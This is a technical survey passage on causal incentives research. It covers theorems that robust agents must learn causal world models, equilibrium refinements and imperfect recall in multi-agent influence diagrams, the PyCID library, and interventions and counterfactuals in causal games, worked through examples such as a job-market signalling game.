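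An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. In the lawn example, an agent with regret of at most 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate could be between about 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the regret roughly halves this error. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even with agents that had fairly high regret, the method recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing.

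This result is interesting for causal inference because the agent's decision alone is enough to discover causal structure, whereas researchers usually measure the responses of many variables to interventions. Richens and Everitt show that optimal decisions under interventions almost always suffice to answer every question about interventions. They contrast this with the causal hierarchy theorem, by Bareinboim and co-authors, under which passive observation almost never does.

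The result also applies to transfer learning, in which a system trained under one set of conditions has to work under another. Suppose a classifier learns from plentiful data on features and labels, but the data do not reveal whether the labels cause the features or the other way round. No training method can then guarantee good performance after every intervention on either, because one could use its output to work out which causes which, and the data do not contain that information.

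### How much the assumptions carry

The robustness assumption is very strong, because random mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables, and the agent must do well under every such distribution. No real system comes close to this. Richens and Everitt expect that less robust agents would still have to know part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish how much.

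The result is also less surprising given that the agent must respond well to information like "somebody has turned the sprinkler on", which already requires knowing what the sprinkler does. The harder and more interesting claim is that such an agent must also know how variables it never observes are related, because these relations affect which decision is best.

"Learned" has a weak sense here as well. The theorem shows that the policies contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores this information in one place or reasons with it. The agent may also get some of the information from data collected after conditions change, since the theorem does not restrict how the agent arrives at its policies.

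Richens and Everitt suggest that robust agents must have models that can support causal definitions of safety concepts, including harm. This goes further than the theorem, because a causal Bayesian network predicts the results of interventions, whereas counterfactual harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Treatments A and B lead to recovery equally often, so they look identical in a network whose only variables are treatment and recovery. An agent could therefore perfectly learn the network that the theorem requires and still be unable to tell which treatment kills people who would have lived.

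Assuming an unmediated decision excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proofs and predicted that others could remove it.

### Extensions and outside users

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a short paper by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan of Oregon State University, removes this restriction. It gives an algorithm that recovers a causal influence diagram even when the decision affects other variables. The algorithm works backwards from utility, as before, and at each step uses Richens and Everitt's procedure to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. The algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision affects directly, and the short version of the paper covers only agents that decide optimally.

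Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider two agents that share a utility function but make separate decisions. If one agent is robust, an observer can recover the causal model from its decisions and use it to find the best policy for the other. In their example, the observer learns from the recovered model that the only variable the second agent observes is irrelevant to the task. The full paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), appeared at NeurIPS and extends the results to sequences of decisions in partially observable environments.

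Neither author worked on the original theorem. They motivate their papers with industrial robots and self-driving cars, and state no AI safety aim in the short paper or in the abstract of the full one. They use the earlier work in both a proof and an algorithm, so this is outside use in the strict sense. It is a stronger example of outside use than any from the debate about harm.

DeepMind researchers took a different route to reinforcement learning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to interventions with competence at many goals. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, where it can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. On each goal, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$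 times the best possible. From the policy of such an agent, one can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to any particular next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.25 when $n = 10$, 0.07 when $n = 100$ and 0.02 when $n = 1000$. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore know accurately what its actions do, even if it fails fairly often. It may still know little about rare events, because the error can be large relative to a small $P$.

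The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches its choice. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent must choose between betting that the door will open at most $k$ times in 100 presses and betting that it will open more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so we can estimate roughly how often the button works from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. The argument fails for an agent that only pursues goals it can reach in a single step. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from even perfect performance on such goals, since the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

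This theorem recovers less causal structure than the 2024 one because it yields the effects of actions on the state as a whole, without a graph of how the parts of the state affect one another. However, it is closer to the usual concerns of reinforcement learning, and the paper presents it as the missing counterpart to two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's algorithm derives the world model from a policy and its goals. Everitt and Richens co-wrote the paper, so this counts as an extension by the original team.

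ICLR selected the paper containing the 2024 theorem for an oral presentation and gave it an honourable mention for its outstanding paper award. Papers on world models, the predictive models that some agents use for planning, soon cited it, including *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (2024), which concerns robots and other physical systems. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both theorems in developing further results about what competent agents must represent. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) also cites both, along with Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension and the original paper on incentives by Everitt and colleagues.

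## Equilibrium refinements for multi-agent influence diagrams

The theorems so far concern one decision maker, or two with the same goal. When agents have different goals, an analyst has to look for equilibria instead of a single optimal policy. To study incentives in such settings, safety researchers turned to the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which was by then twenty years old.

Game theorists use stricter conditions than Nash equilibrium, called refinements, to rule out implausible equilibria. In 2001 Koller and Milch listed the relation between MAIDs and these refinements as an open question, but work on MAIDs over the next two decades mostly used Nash equilibrium.

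### How a MAID shows strategic dependence

Koller and Milch argued in the journal version of their paper that game trees and payoff tables obscure much of the structure of real games. A MAID is most useful for showing which decisions depend on which others. A decision $D$ *strategically relies* on another decision $D'$ if changing only the rule at $D'$ can make an optimal rule at $D$ suboptimal.

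To test for this, one gives $D'$ an extra parent $\Pi_{D'}$ for its rule, as in the definition of solubility. Suppose $D$ belongs to player $a$, and let $U_a(D)$ be her utility nodes downstream of $D$. Then $D$ relies on $D'$ in some game with this graph if and only if

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp U_a(D) \mid \mathrm{Pa}(D) \cup \{D\}.$$

Seeing what somebody did does not always make their rule irrelevant. Suppose Alice looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and Bob sees her bet but not the card before making his own. If the card affects his payoff, Bob needs to know how Alice bets in order to work out what her bet implies about the card. In the graph, her bet is a collider, and Bob's observation of it opens the path

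Alice's rule → Alice's bet ← Card → Bob's payoff

An analyst can collect these dependencies in a *relevance graph*, whose nodes are the decisions. In the earlier example of the neighbours and the tree, Bob's decision about the tree doctor relies on neither of Alice's decisions, so the analyst can solve it first, then her decision about the patio, and finally her decision about the poison. When decisions rely on one another in a cycle, the analyst has to solve them together as a smaller game, and can then treat them as chance nodes when solving the next group.

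This can save a lot of computation. In the example of landowners along a new road, each decision relies only on those about the plot opposite and the next plot to the south, so the game splits into pairs of facing plots. With three types of building and four plots, the game tree has 6,561 leaves, and the standard methods of the time would have needed a payoff table with more than $10^{27}$ entries. Koller and Milch's algorithm solved the game for a road with 34 plots, whose tree would have $3^{68}$ leaves, in about an hour and 21 minutes.

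### Subgames in a diagram

The best-known refinement relies on the idea of a subgame, a part of the game that the players could treat as a game of its own. In a tree, a subgame is a node together with everything that follows it, provided that this does not split an information set. (If it did, a player inside the subgame might be unable to tell whether she was in it.)

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, defined the corresponding idea for MAIDs. They first extended the test for strategic dependence to chance and utility nodes, so that it also shows whether the probabilities at a node could affect the best rule for a decision. One can then find a subgame as follows:

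1. Choose a set of variables that contains everything relevant to each decision in the set.
2. Add any variable that lies on a directed path between two members of the set, and repeat both steps until there is nothing left to add.
3. Fix the values of the variables outside the set. Each way of fixing those that have arrows into the set gives a separate game.

A set of policies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept for game trees in 1965 to remove equilibria that rest on empty threats.

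### An entry game with an empty threat

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. The incumbent sees whether the firm enters and then either shares the market or starts a price war. The entrant's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the entrant knows which. These costs affect the entrant's profit but not the incumbent's.

Cost → Entry → Response
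Cost → Entrant's profit, Entry → Entrant's profit, Response → Entrant's profit
Entry → Incumbent's profit, Response → Incumbent's profit

| | Entrant with low costs | Entrant with high costs | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, price war | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the firm always enters and the incumbent shares the market. In another, the incumbent plans to start a price war if the firm enters, so the firm stays out whatever its costs. Neither can gain by deviating alone, because the firm would lose money by entering, and the incumbent's plan doesn't affect its payoff if the firm stays out. But the threat is not credible, because if the firm did enter, the incumbent would get 1 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

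The MAID makes this easy to detect. The incumbent sees whether the firm has entered, and its own profit depends only on that and on how it responds. It can therefore choose its best response without knowing the firm's costs or decision rule, so its response and profit form a subgame. In the version of this subgame where the firm has entered, starting a price war is not a Nash equilibrium, so subgame perfection rules out the threat.

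Subgame perfection on the game tree fails to remove it. The tree starts with a chance move that sets the entrant's costs, so entry can lead to either of two nodes. The incumbent cannot tell these nodes apart, so they are in the same information set, and a subgame starting at either one would split that set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

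Hammond and colleagues give an example in which the MAID has four proper subgames and the corresponding game tree has none. Some of these subgames leave out later moves, which a subgame of a tree cannot do. For instance, if one player's payoff does not depend on what a second player does afterwards, an analyst can solve the first player's decision without considering the second player's.

The extra subgames make subgame perfection stricter, but game theorists could already reject the equilibria it now rules out. Other refinements, such as sequential equilibrium, require a sensible response at every information set, whether or not a subgame starts there, so they rule out the incumbent's threat even on the game tree. The extra subgames let analysts use subgame perfection, a simpler concept, in more games and solve more of each game in separate pieces.

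### Trembling hands

Subgame perfection is no help with decisions that all rely on one another, because no subgame separates them. For these cases Hammond and colleagues adapted another of Selten's refinements, *trembling-hand perfection*, which asks whether an equilibrium would survive if players occasionally made mistakes. One requires every player to choose every action with at least some small probability, finds a Nash equilibrium of this perturbed game, and then lets the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium $\pi$ is trembling-hand perfect if there are perturbed games with equilibria $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that

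$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \pi_k = \pi$$

as the mistakes become arbitrarily rare.

In their example, two governments use algorithms that decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. Suppose each gets 0 if neither attacks and −1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0 and the victim gets −3. Peace is then a Nash equilibrium, since attacking a peaceful opponent gains nothing. But if the opponent attacks by mistake with probability $\varepsilon > 0$, attacking yields $-\varepsilon$ on average and refraining yields $-3\varepsilon$, so attacking is better however small $\varepsilon$ is. Only the equilibrium in which both attack is trembling-hand perfect. A refinement selects the equilibria that cautious, self-interested players might settle on, and these can be worse for everyone than the equilibria it rejects.

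In the entry game, trembling-hand perfection removes the price-war threat in both representations. If the firm sometimes enters by mistake, the incumbent sometimes has to carry out its plan, and then sharing is strictly better.

### Equivalence with game trees

Hammond and colleagues gave procedures for converting MAIDs to game trees and back, and proved what each conversion preserves. They did this because a new definition of subgame perfection would be of little use to game theorists if it described a different kind of game.

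To convert a MAID to a tree, one orders the variables so that each comes after its parents, then branches on them in that order. Two nodes for the same decision belong to the same information set if the player has observed the same values at both. Branching on only the decisions and the variables that some player observes before deciding is enough to find equilibria, and can make the tree much smaller.

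Converting a tree into a MAID needs some judgement, because several nodes of the tree may represent one real-world variable. For example, the incumbent's response is a single decision that appears on several branches. A tree does not show which nodes belong together, so the modeller has to supply this information to get a compact diagram. The resulting MAID may also contain combinations of observations that could never occur in the tree, and the conversion assigns these a payoff of zero.

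With these conventions,

- a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium in the tree exactly when the matching policies are a Nash equilibrium in the MAID;
- the same is true of trembling-hand perfect equilibria;
- every subgame of the tree has an equivalent subgame in the MAID, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also subgame perfect in the tree.

The entry game shows that the converse of the last result is false. The proofs follow fairly directly from the conversions, since an information set in a tree corresponds to a particular set of observed values in a MAID. The results are useful mainly because they guarantee that moving from trees to MAIDs does not lose any of these concepts.

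### Players who forget

Koller and Milch's algorithm assumes perfect recall, the equivalent of "no forgetting" for games. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) drops this assumption. It distinguishes *forgetful* players, who don't remember what they saw or chose earlier, from *absent-minded* players, who don't remember whether they have already made a decision. The paper shows the difference by drawing decision rules as nodes alongside the decisions. A forgetful player has a separate rule for each decision, whereas an absent-minded player has a single rule with arrows to several decisions.

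In these games there may be no Nash equilibrium in *behavioural policies*, where a player randomises separately at each decision. The forgetful example is a version of matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 to him if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he can't remember what he submitted. If his two choices disagree, he forfeits and loses 1.

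Suppose Bob chooses heads with probability $p$ in advance and with probability $q$ on the day. No equilibrium can exist, for the following reasons:

1. If Alice always chose heads, Bob would choose tails both times, and Alice would then switch to tails. The same applies if she always chose tails. So in any equilibrium Alice must randomise.
2. Alice is willing to randomise only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. That requires $pq = (1-p)(1-q)$, which simplifies to $p + q = 1$.
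3. Bob then forfeits with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least one half. When he doesn't forfeit, he breaks even on average, so his expected payoff is at most −0.5.
4. But Bob could get at least 0 by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, whichever is better against Alice's policy. So he is not playing a best response.

Nash's existence theorem depends on a blend of two best responses normally being a best response too. If Alice chooses heads half the time, "always heads" and "always tails" are both best responses for Bob. But under a behavioural policy halfway between them, he tosses a fresh coin each time and forfeits half of his games.

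A *mixed policy* solves Bob's problem by letting him randomise once, at the start. He tosses a coin and commits to choosing heads twice or tails twice. If Alice also tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing policy, and both get 0 on average. Every MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, by Nash's original theorem. But a mixed policy can be very long to write down. In the earlier example of a decision with 256 deterministic rules, a behavioural policy needs only 8 probabilities, while a mixed policy needs one for each rule.

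Mixed policies can also be worse for an absent-minded player. In a well-known puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether she has already passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and staying on the road 1. If she picks a deterministic rule at the start, she does the same thing at both exits and can never get more than 1. If she instead leaves each exit with probability 1/3, her average is

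$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

A player who is merely forgetful never has this reason to randomise. Fox and colleagues proved that for any behavioural policy such a player uses, some deterministic policy does at least as well against the same opponents.

This matters for machine learning because designers often train agents to choose actions from the current state alone. Such an agent applies the same rule at every step without knowing which step it is on, so it counts as absent-minded. Teams can have the same problem when their members cannot communicate, even if each member has a perfect memory.

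Perfect recall guarantees a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, but so does a weaker condition, *sufficient recall*, for which Fox and colleagues cite *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008). Sufficient recall requires only that no player's own decisions rely on one another in a cycle, which is the solubility condition from single-agent diagrams applied to each player separately. If the decisions of all the players together contain no such cycle, there is also an equilibrium in which no player randomises. One can check both conditions quickly from the graph.

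Subgame perfection is stricter than Nash equilibrium, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium can fail to exist in more games. Fox's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, includes a MAID with no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibria and a secret signal

Players can sometimes do better by coordinating through a mediator. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the mediator draws a deterministic policy for each player from a known joint distribution and tells each player only her own. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from her recommended policy. Fox and colleagues defined correlated equilibria for MAIDs, and also a variant in which the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player has to act. They adapted the variant from work on game trees by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise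 Forges.

Their example shows why the timing matters. Alice is hardworking or lazy with equal probability, and she applies to Bob for a job by sending one of two signals, neither of which directly affects her payoff. Bob gets 10 if he hires a hardworking Alice, 0 if he hires a lazy one, and 6 if he hires nobody. If hired, Alice gets 4 if she is hardworking and 6 if she is lazy. Otherwise she gets 0.

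If the mediator gives Alice a complete policy at the start, that policy must include the signal to send if she is hardworking. A lazy Alice can then send the same signal, so Bob learns nothing useful from the signals and never hires her. In every correlated equilibrium, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6.

Now suppose the mediator waits until Alice knows her type. The mediator picks one of the signals at random as a password, reveals it to Alice only if she is hardworking, and advises Bob to hire her only if she sends it. A lazy Alice has to guess and is right half the time. An applicant who sends the password is therefore hardworking with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3 to Bob, more than the 6 he gets by rejecting her. On average, Alice now gets 3.5 and Bob 6.5, so both are better off.

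The variant is also easier to compute. Fox and colleagues showed that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time (so the work grows manageably with the size of the game) if the players have sufficient recall and the graph has bounded *treewidth*, which roughly means it is not too far from a tree. Nobody knew whether the same was true of ordinary correlated equilibria. An earlier method for game trees, by Wan Huang and von Stengel, required perfect recall, so this is a small extension of a result from game theory.

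### How hard the problems are

Fox and colleagues also classified the difficulty of three questions about behavioural policies. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the evidence for it, and in coNP if the same is true of a "no" answer. The superscript PP means that the check itself may require computing probabilities in a large network, which is hard in general.

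| Question | Any MAID | Bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can a player expect more than a given amount against fixed opponents? | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | NP-complete |
| Are given policies a Nash equilibrium? | $\mathrm{coNP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | coNP-complete |

"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. So even when the probabilities are easy to compute, finding a best response is generally intractable for a player with many decisions, and Fox and colleagues advise modellers to keep the number of decisions small. Deciding whether a game without sufficient recall has any behavioural equilibrium is harder still, and even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time. Some of these hardness results draw on earlier theory about influence diagrams with one decision maker, and several of the proofs translate known hard problems into MAIDs.

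### The PyCID library

When Hammond and colleagues wrote their paper, there was plenty of software for game trees and payoff tables but none for MAIDs. They released their code as part of PyCID, the Python library that the working group also uses for its incentive criteria. The group presented the library in 2021 at SciPy, a conference on scientific computing.

A user describes a game by listing its nodes, arrows and players. From this graph alone, PyCID can draw the relevance graph and find all the subgames. Once the user adds probabilities and payoffs, PyCID can compute every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises. It starts with the smallest subgames and works outwards. If two actions are equally good, it explores both.

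When several decisions rely on one another, PyCID converts only that part of the game to a tree and passes it to Gambit, a popular open-source program for solving games. Hammond and colleagues argue that this never takes more computation than solving the whole game as a tree, and often takes exponentially less. In the thesis, Fox more cautiously claims an exponential saving in the best case. The method modifies Koller and Milch's algorithm, which is the source of the basic saving.

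PyCID also includes older work from outside the group. It can test for all four of the reasoning patterns that Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified in 2007. Each pattern can give a player in a MAID a reason to care about a decision, such as wanting to influence what somebody else believes.

### Who has taken up the refinements

The results have passed the first step of adoption, publication in the field's venues. The paper on refinements appeared at AAMAS, the multi-agent systems conference, and the one on imperfect recall appeared at TARK, where it won the best paper award, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group. Gal, an expert on MAIDs from outside the group, has also studied the work closely as an examiner of Fox's thesis.

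There is little other evidence of outside use. The clearest extension, *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, AAMAS 2025), deals with players who disagree about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. But Francis Rhys Ward belongs to the working group, so this is not outside use. The documented uses of PyCID, including the simulations of unfair predictors described earlier, are also by its developers and their co-authors. PyCID links to Gambit and depends on pgmpy, but this shows only that the group uses the field's software.

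Economics and game theory journals have not taken up the refinements, as far as the published record shows. These journals were open to MAIDs, since one of them published the original formalism. MaRDI, a database of mathematical research, lists about thirty works that cite the 2003 paper by Koller and Milch, including studies of airport security, antitrust enforcement and algorithms for finding Nash equilibria. Four are by members of the working group and their co-authors. None of the other titles suggests an interest in MAID subgames, and many of those works are too old to have used the refinements.

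Researchers are also interested in the underlying problems. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) examines several equilibrium concepts for forgetful and absent-minded players and how hard the equilibria are to compute, much as Fox and colleagues did a year earlier. However, it defines its games as trees and takes its definitions from the standard literature on tree-form games.

One likely reason is that, although the equivalence theorems show that MAIDs preserve the familiar equilibria, they also imply that game theorists can find those equilibria on a tree instead. Models in economics papers often have only a few moves, so the reduction in computation may not justify learning a new formalism. MAIDs have a stronger advantage for questions that an ordinary tree does not represent explicitly, such as how the players' behaviour would change if somebody intervened on one variable.

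## Interventions and counterfactuals in games

Policymakers often want to know how changing the rules of a game would affect people's behaviour. An ordinary causal model represents such a change by replacing the equation for one variable and leaving the other equations unchanged. This can give wrong predictions in a game, because players who learn of the change may choose new strategies. If a government made everybody go to university, for example, employers would probably stop treating a degree as a sign of diligence, even though the government had not changed their hiring rules.

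*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework that tracks these reactions. Its causal games are MAIDs whose arrows represent causes, so the model that results from any choice of policies also predicts the effects of interventions. The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a general AI journal.

### Strategies as variables

The paper's main example is a version of Michael Spence's 1973 job-market game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and she decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire her. It can see whether she has a degree but not whether she is hard-working.

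Temperament → University → Hiring
Temperament → Worker's payoff, University → Worker's payoff, Hiring → Worker's payoff
Temperament → Firm's payoff, Hiring → Firm's payoff

The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers her payoff by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. It also loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working applicant.

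Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called its *mechanism*. The mechanism of a decision is the player's decision rule, written $\Pi_D$ as in the test for strategic dependence. The mechanism of any other variable, written $\Theta_V$, is the table of probabilities or payoffs that governs it. They then draw arrows between the mechanisms, and the result is called a *mechanised graph*. For example, an arrow from $\Theta_{\text{Temperament}}$ to $\Pi_{\text{Hiring}}$ means that the firm's best hiring rule depends on how common hard-working applicants are.

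In the job-market game, the worker's decision rule and the firm's hiring rule each have incoming arrows from the temperament probabilities, that player's own payoffs and the other player's rule. The two rules therefore form a cycle. An ordinary influence diagram does not allow cycles, but this one correctly shows that each player's best choice depends on the other's.

A graphical criterion determines which of these arrows are needed. Suppose that $D$ belongs to player $i$ and affects at least one of her utility nodes, and let $U_i(D)$ be those nodes. Take the graph with no arrows between mechanisms. The mechanism $M_V$ can then affect which rules are best responses at $D$ if and only if

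$$M_V \not\perp U_i(D) \mid \mathrm{Pa}(D) \cup \{D\} \quad\text{or}\quad M_V \not\perp \mathrm{Pa}(D).$$

The first condition is Koller and Milch's test, extended from decision rules to all mechanisms. The second is needed because a best response only has to be sensible in situations that can arise. If there were no lazy workers, a rule under which lazy workers act foolishly could still be a best response. The temperament probabilities therefore matter to a worker who already knows her own temperament. If players must choose sensibly even in situations that never arise, as under subgame perfection, that arrow disappears.

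Researchers in causal inference often assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails in games whenever players adapt to the change.

It remains to specify how the players choose their rules. An equation won't do, because several rules may be equally good. Hammond and colleagues instead use a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules a player might choose for each setting of the other mechanisms, and must always list at least one. If the player chooses best responses, the relation is

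$$\pi_D \in r_D(\mathbf{m}) \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D} \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}[U_i],$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ contains all the other mechanisms, including the other decision rules $\pi_{-D}$. A set of policies that satisfies every relation is a *rational outcome*. When each player has one decision and chooses best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe the equilibrium refinements from the previous section, or a player who is content to come within some small amount of the best payoff.

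A game can have many rational outcomes, so the answer to a causal question is generally a set of values. One can still get a definite answer by asking, for instance, whether an intervention would raise a player's payoff in *every* Nash equilibrium.

### Announced and unannounced changes

The job-market game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- **Nobody goes to university.** The firm hires every applicant without a degree. It never meets a graduate, so its rule may say to hire graduates with any probability at all. The worker's average payoff is 5.
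- **Some go.** Lazy workers stay away and half of the hard-working ones go. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the other applicants. The worker averages 4.
- **Everybody goes.** The firm hires every graduate, and would hire somebody without a degree at most 60% of the time. The worker averages 3.5.

In the second equilibrium, which is the least obvious, a hard-working worker gets $5 - 1 = 4$ with a degree and $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ without one, so she is willing to decide by tossing a coin. One in three applicants without a degree is hard-working, so the firm loses 1/3 on average whether it hires or rejects them, and it is also willing to randomise.

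Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of their temperament or wishes. If the firm learns of the lottery before it chooses a hiring rule, it knows that a degree no longer reveals anything. On average, the firm gains 0.5 by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody. The worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, which is 4.25.

If the firm doesn't learn of the lottery, it keeps its old hiring rule, and the effect depends on that rule. The table gives the worker's average payoff under the lottery and under a law that sends everyone to university.

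| Equilibrium before the change | Lottery, unannounced | Lottery, announced | Compulsory university, unannounced | Compulsory university, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Some go | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everybody goes | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The worst case, −1.5, arises when the firm's rule is to reject any graduate. This rule did not lower the firm's payoff while there were no graduates, but an unannounced law would leave every worker with the cost of a degree and no job. If the law were announced, the firm would drop the rule. In the "everybody goes" equilibrium, an unannounced lottery hurts the losers, because the firm is suspicious of anyone without a degree.

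Hammond and colleagues call an unannounced change *post-policy* and an announced one *pre-policy*. The distinction depends on whether the players know about the change when they choose their rules, not on when it takes effect. One predicts the effect of a post-policy change by solving the game and then altering it, and that of a pre-policy change by altering the game and then solving it. The mechanised graph represents both as ordinary interventions. An unannounced lottery replaces the rule for the variable University alone, and it affects only hiring decisions and payoffs. An announced lottery sets the mechanism $\Pi_{\text{University}}$, which has an arrow to the hiring rule, so the firm's strategy can also change.

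The distinction between the two kinds of intervention rarely matters in a single-agent model. Hammond and colleagues treat them as essentially equivalent when the agent's decisions are soluble.

### Counterfactuals with several equilibria

The equilibrium in which some workers go to university shows how a prediction, an intervention and a counterfactual can all differ:

- If we *observe* that a worker went to university, she must be hard-working, and her expected payoff is 4.
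- If somebody secretly *forces* a random worker to go, she is as likely to be lazy as hard-working. The firm hires her, and she gets 3.5.
- If we observe that a worker stayed away and ask what she *would have got* by going, she is probably lazy. Two-thirds of those who stay away are, so the average cost of a degree for them is 5/3, and the answer is $5 - 5/3 = 10/3$.

A MAID can answer the first question and a causal game can answer the second. The third needs a *structural causal game*, which becomes a structural causal model once the players have chosen their policies. (Hammond and colleagues print 3.5 as the only answer to the third question, but this does not follow from their list of equilibria. The equilibrium above gives 10/3, and the one in which nobody goes gives anything from −1.5 to 3.5.)

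Answering a counterfactual question in a game takes the same three steps as in any structural causal model: updating the probabilities of the noise using the evidence, making the hypothetical change, and computing the result. But games raise two additional problems.

Players may randomise, and a policy gives the probability of each action but not how the player randomises. Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of all other applicants, and it has just rejected somebody without a degree. Whether it would have hired her with a degree depends on how it randomises. If the firm tosses one coin per applicant and ignores the degree, it would still have rejected her. If it tosses one coin to decide what to do if she has a degree and another to decide what to do if she doesn't, the chance that it would have hired her is one half. Both procedures produce the same hiring rates, so no data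 on hiring could distinguish them. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins for each situation, and also for each decision rule. This is a reasonable convention, but a different one would give different answers to counterfactual questions.

The other problem is deciding which equilibrium the players would reach in the imagined world. This arises only for announced changes, since otherwise the players keep their policies. Hammond and colleagues consider two principles. Under the *simplicity principle*, we recompute all the players' decision rules from scratch, while under the *closest possible world principle*, we keep every rule that the change could not have affected. The second principle makes better use of the evidence. If we know which of several equally good rules Alice was using, and the change could not have influenced that choice, we should assume that she would still have used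 the same rule. But this principle is harder to apply, because we have to trace the effects of the change through a graph with cycles. Hammond and colleagues provide an algorithm for this in an appendix and use the simplicity principle elsewhere.

The framework makes strong assumptions. All the players must know the game's probabilities and payoffs, and each variable's random noise must be independent of the noise in the others. The analyst must also specify how the players choose their strategies, which an ordinary causal model does not require. But she can then ask questions that neither a game tree nor a causal model could express alone.

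### Changes that only some players know about

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) covers cases between announcing an intervention to every player and hiding it from all of them, by allowing each player to know about some interventions and not others.

The job-market game shows why this matters. In the starting equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everybody. The share of hard-working workers then falls from one half to one fifth.

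- If nobody finds out, the firm carries on hiring everyone, and each worker gets 5.
- If only the firm finds out, it expects to lose 1 by hiring an applicant and 0.2 by rejecting her. It therefore rejects everybody, and each worker gets 0.
- If the workers find out too, the hard-working ones may try to distinguish themselves. In one new equilibrium, they all go to university along with half of the lazy ones, and the firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. Hard-working workers then get 1 on average, and lazy ones still get 0.

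To model the case in which only the firm finds out, one fixes the workers' decision rule at its old value, changes the temperament probabilities, and lets the hiring rule adjust. Mishra and colleagues show that one can build every intervention in this way from four operations:

1. Change how an ordinary variable gets its value, for instance by setting it to a constant.
2. Change a mechanism, which may mean replacing a table of probabilities or the way a player selects her decision rule.
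3. Add a variable.
4. Remove a variable.

They define an intervention as a function that maps the probability distributions of a game's rational outcomes to those of a modified game. They prove that the four operations are sound and complete, meaning that each is a valid intervention and any valid intervention can be broken down into a series of them. The first operation is redundant, because removing a variable and adding it back with a new rule has the same effect, but they include it for convenience.

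This completeness result is less surprising than the ones for value of information, since one would expect to reach any modified game if one can add or delete any variable and rewrite any rule. The theorem is still useful to people writing software or proofs about causal games, because they have only four cases to check.

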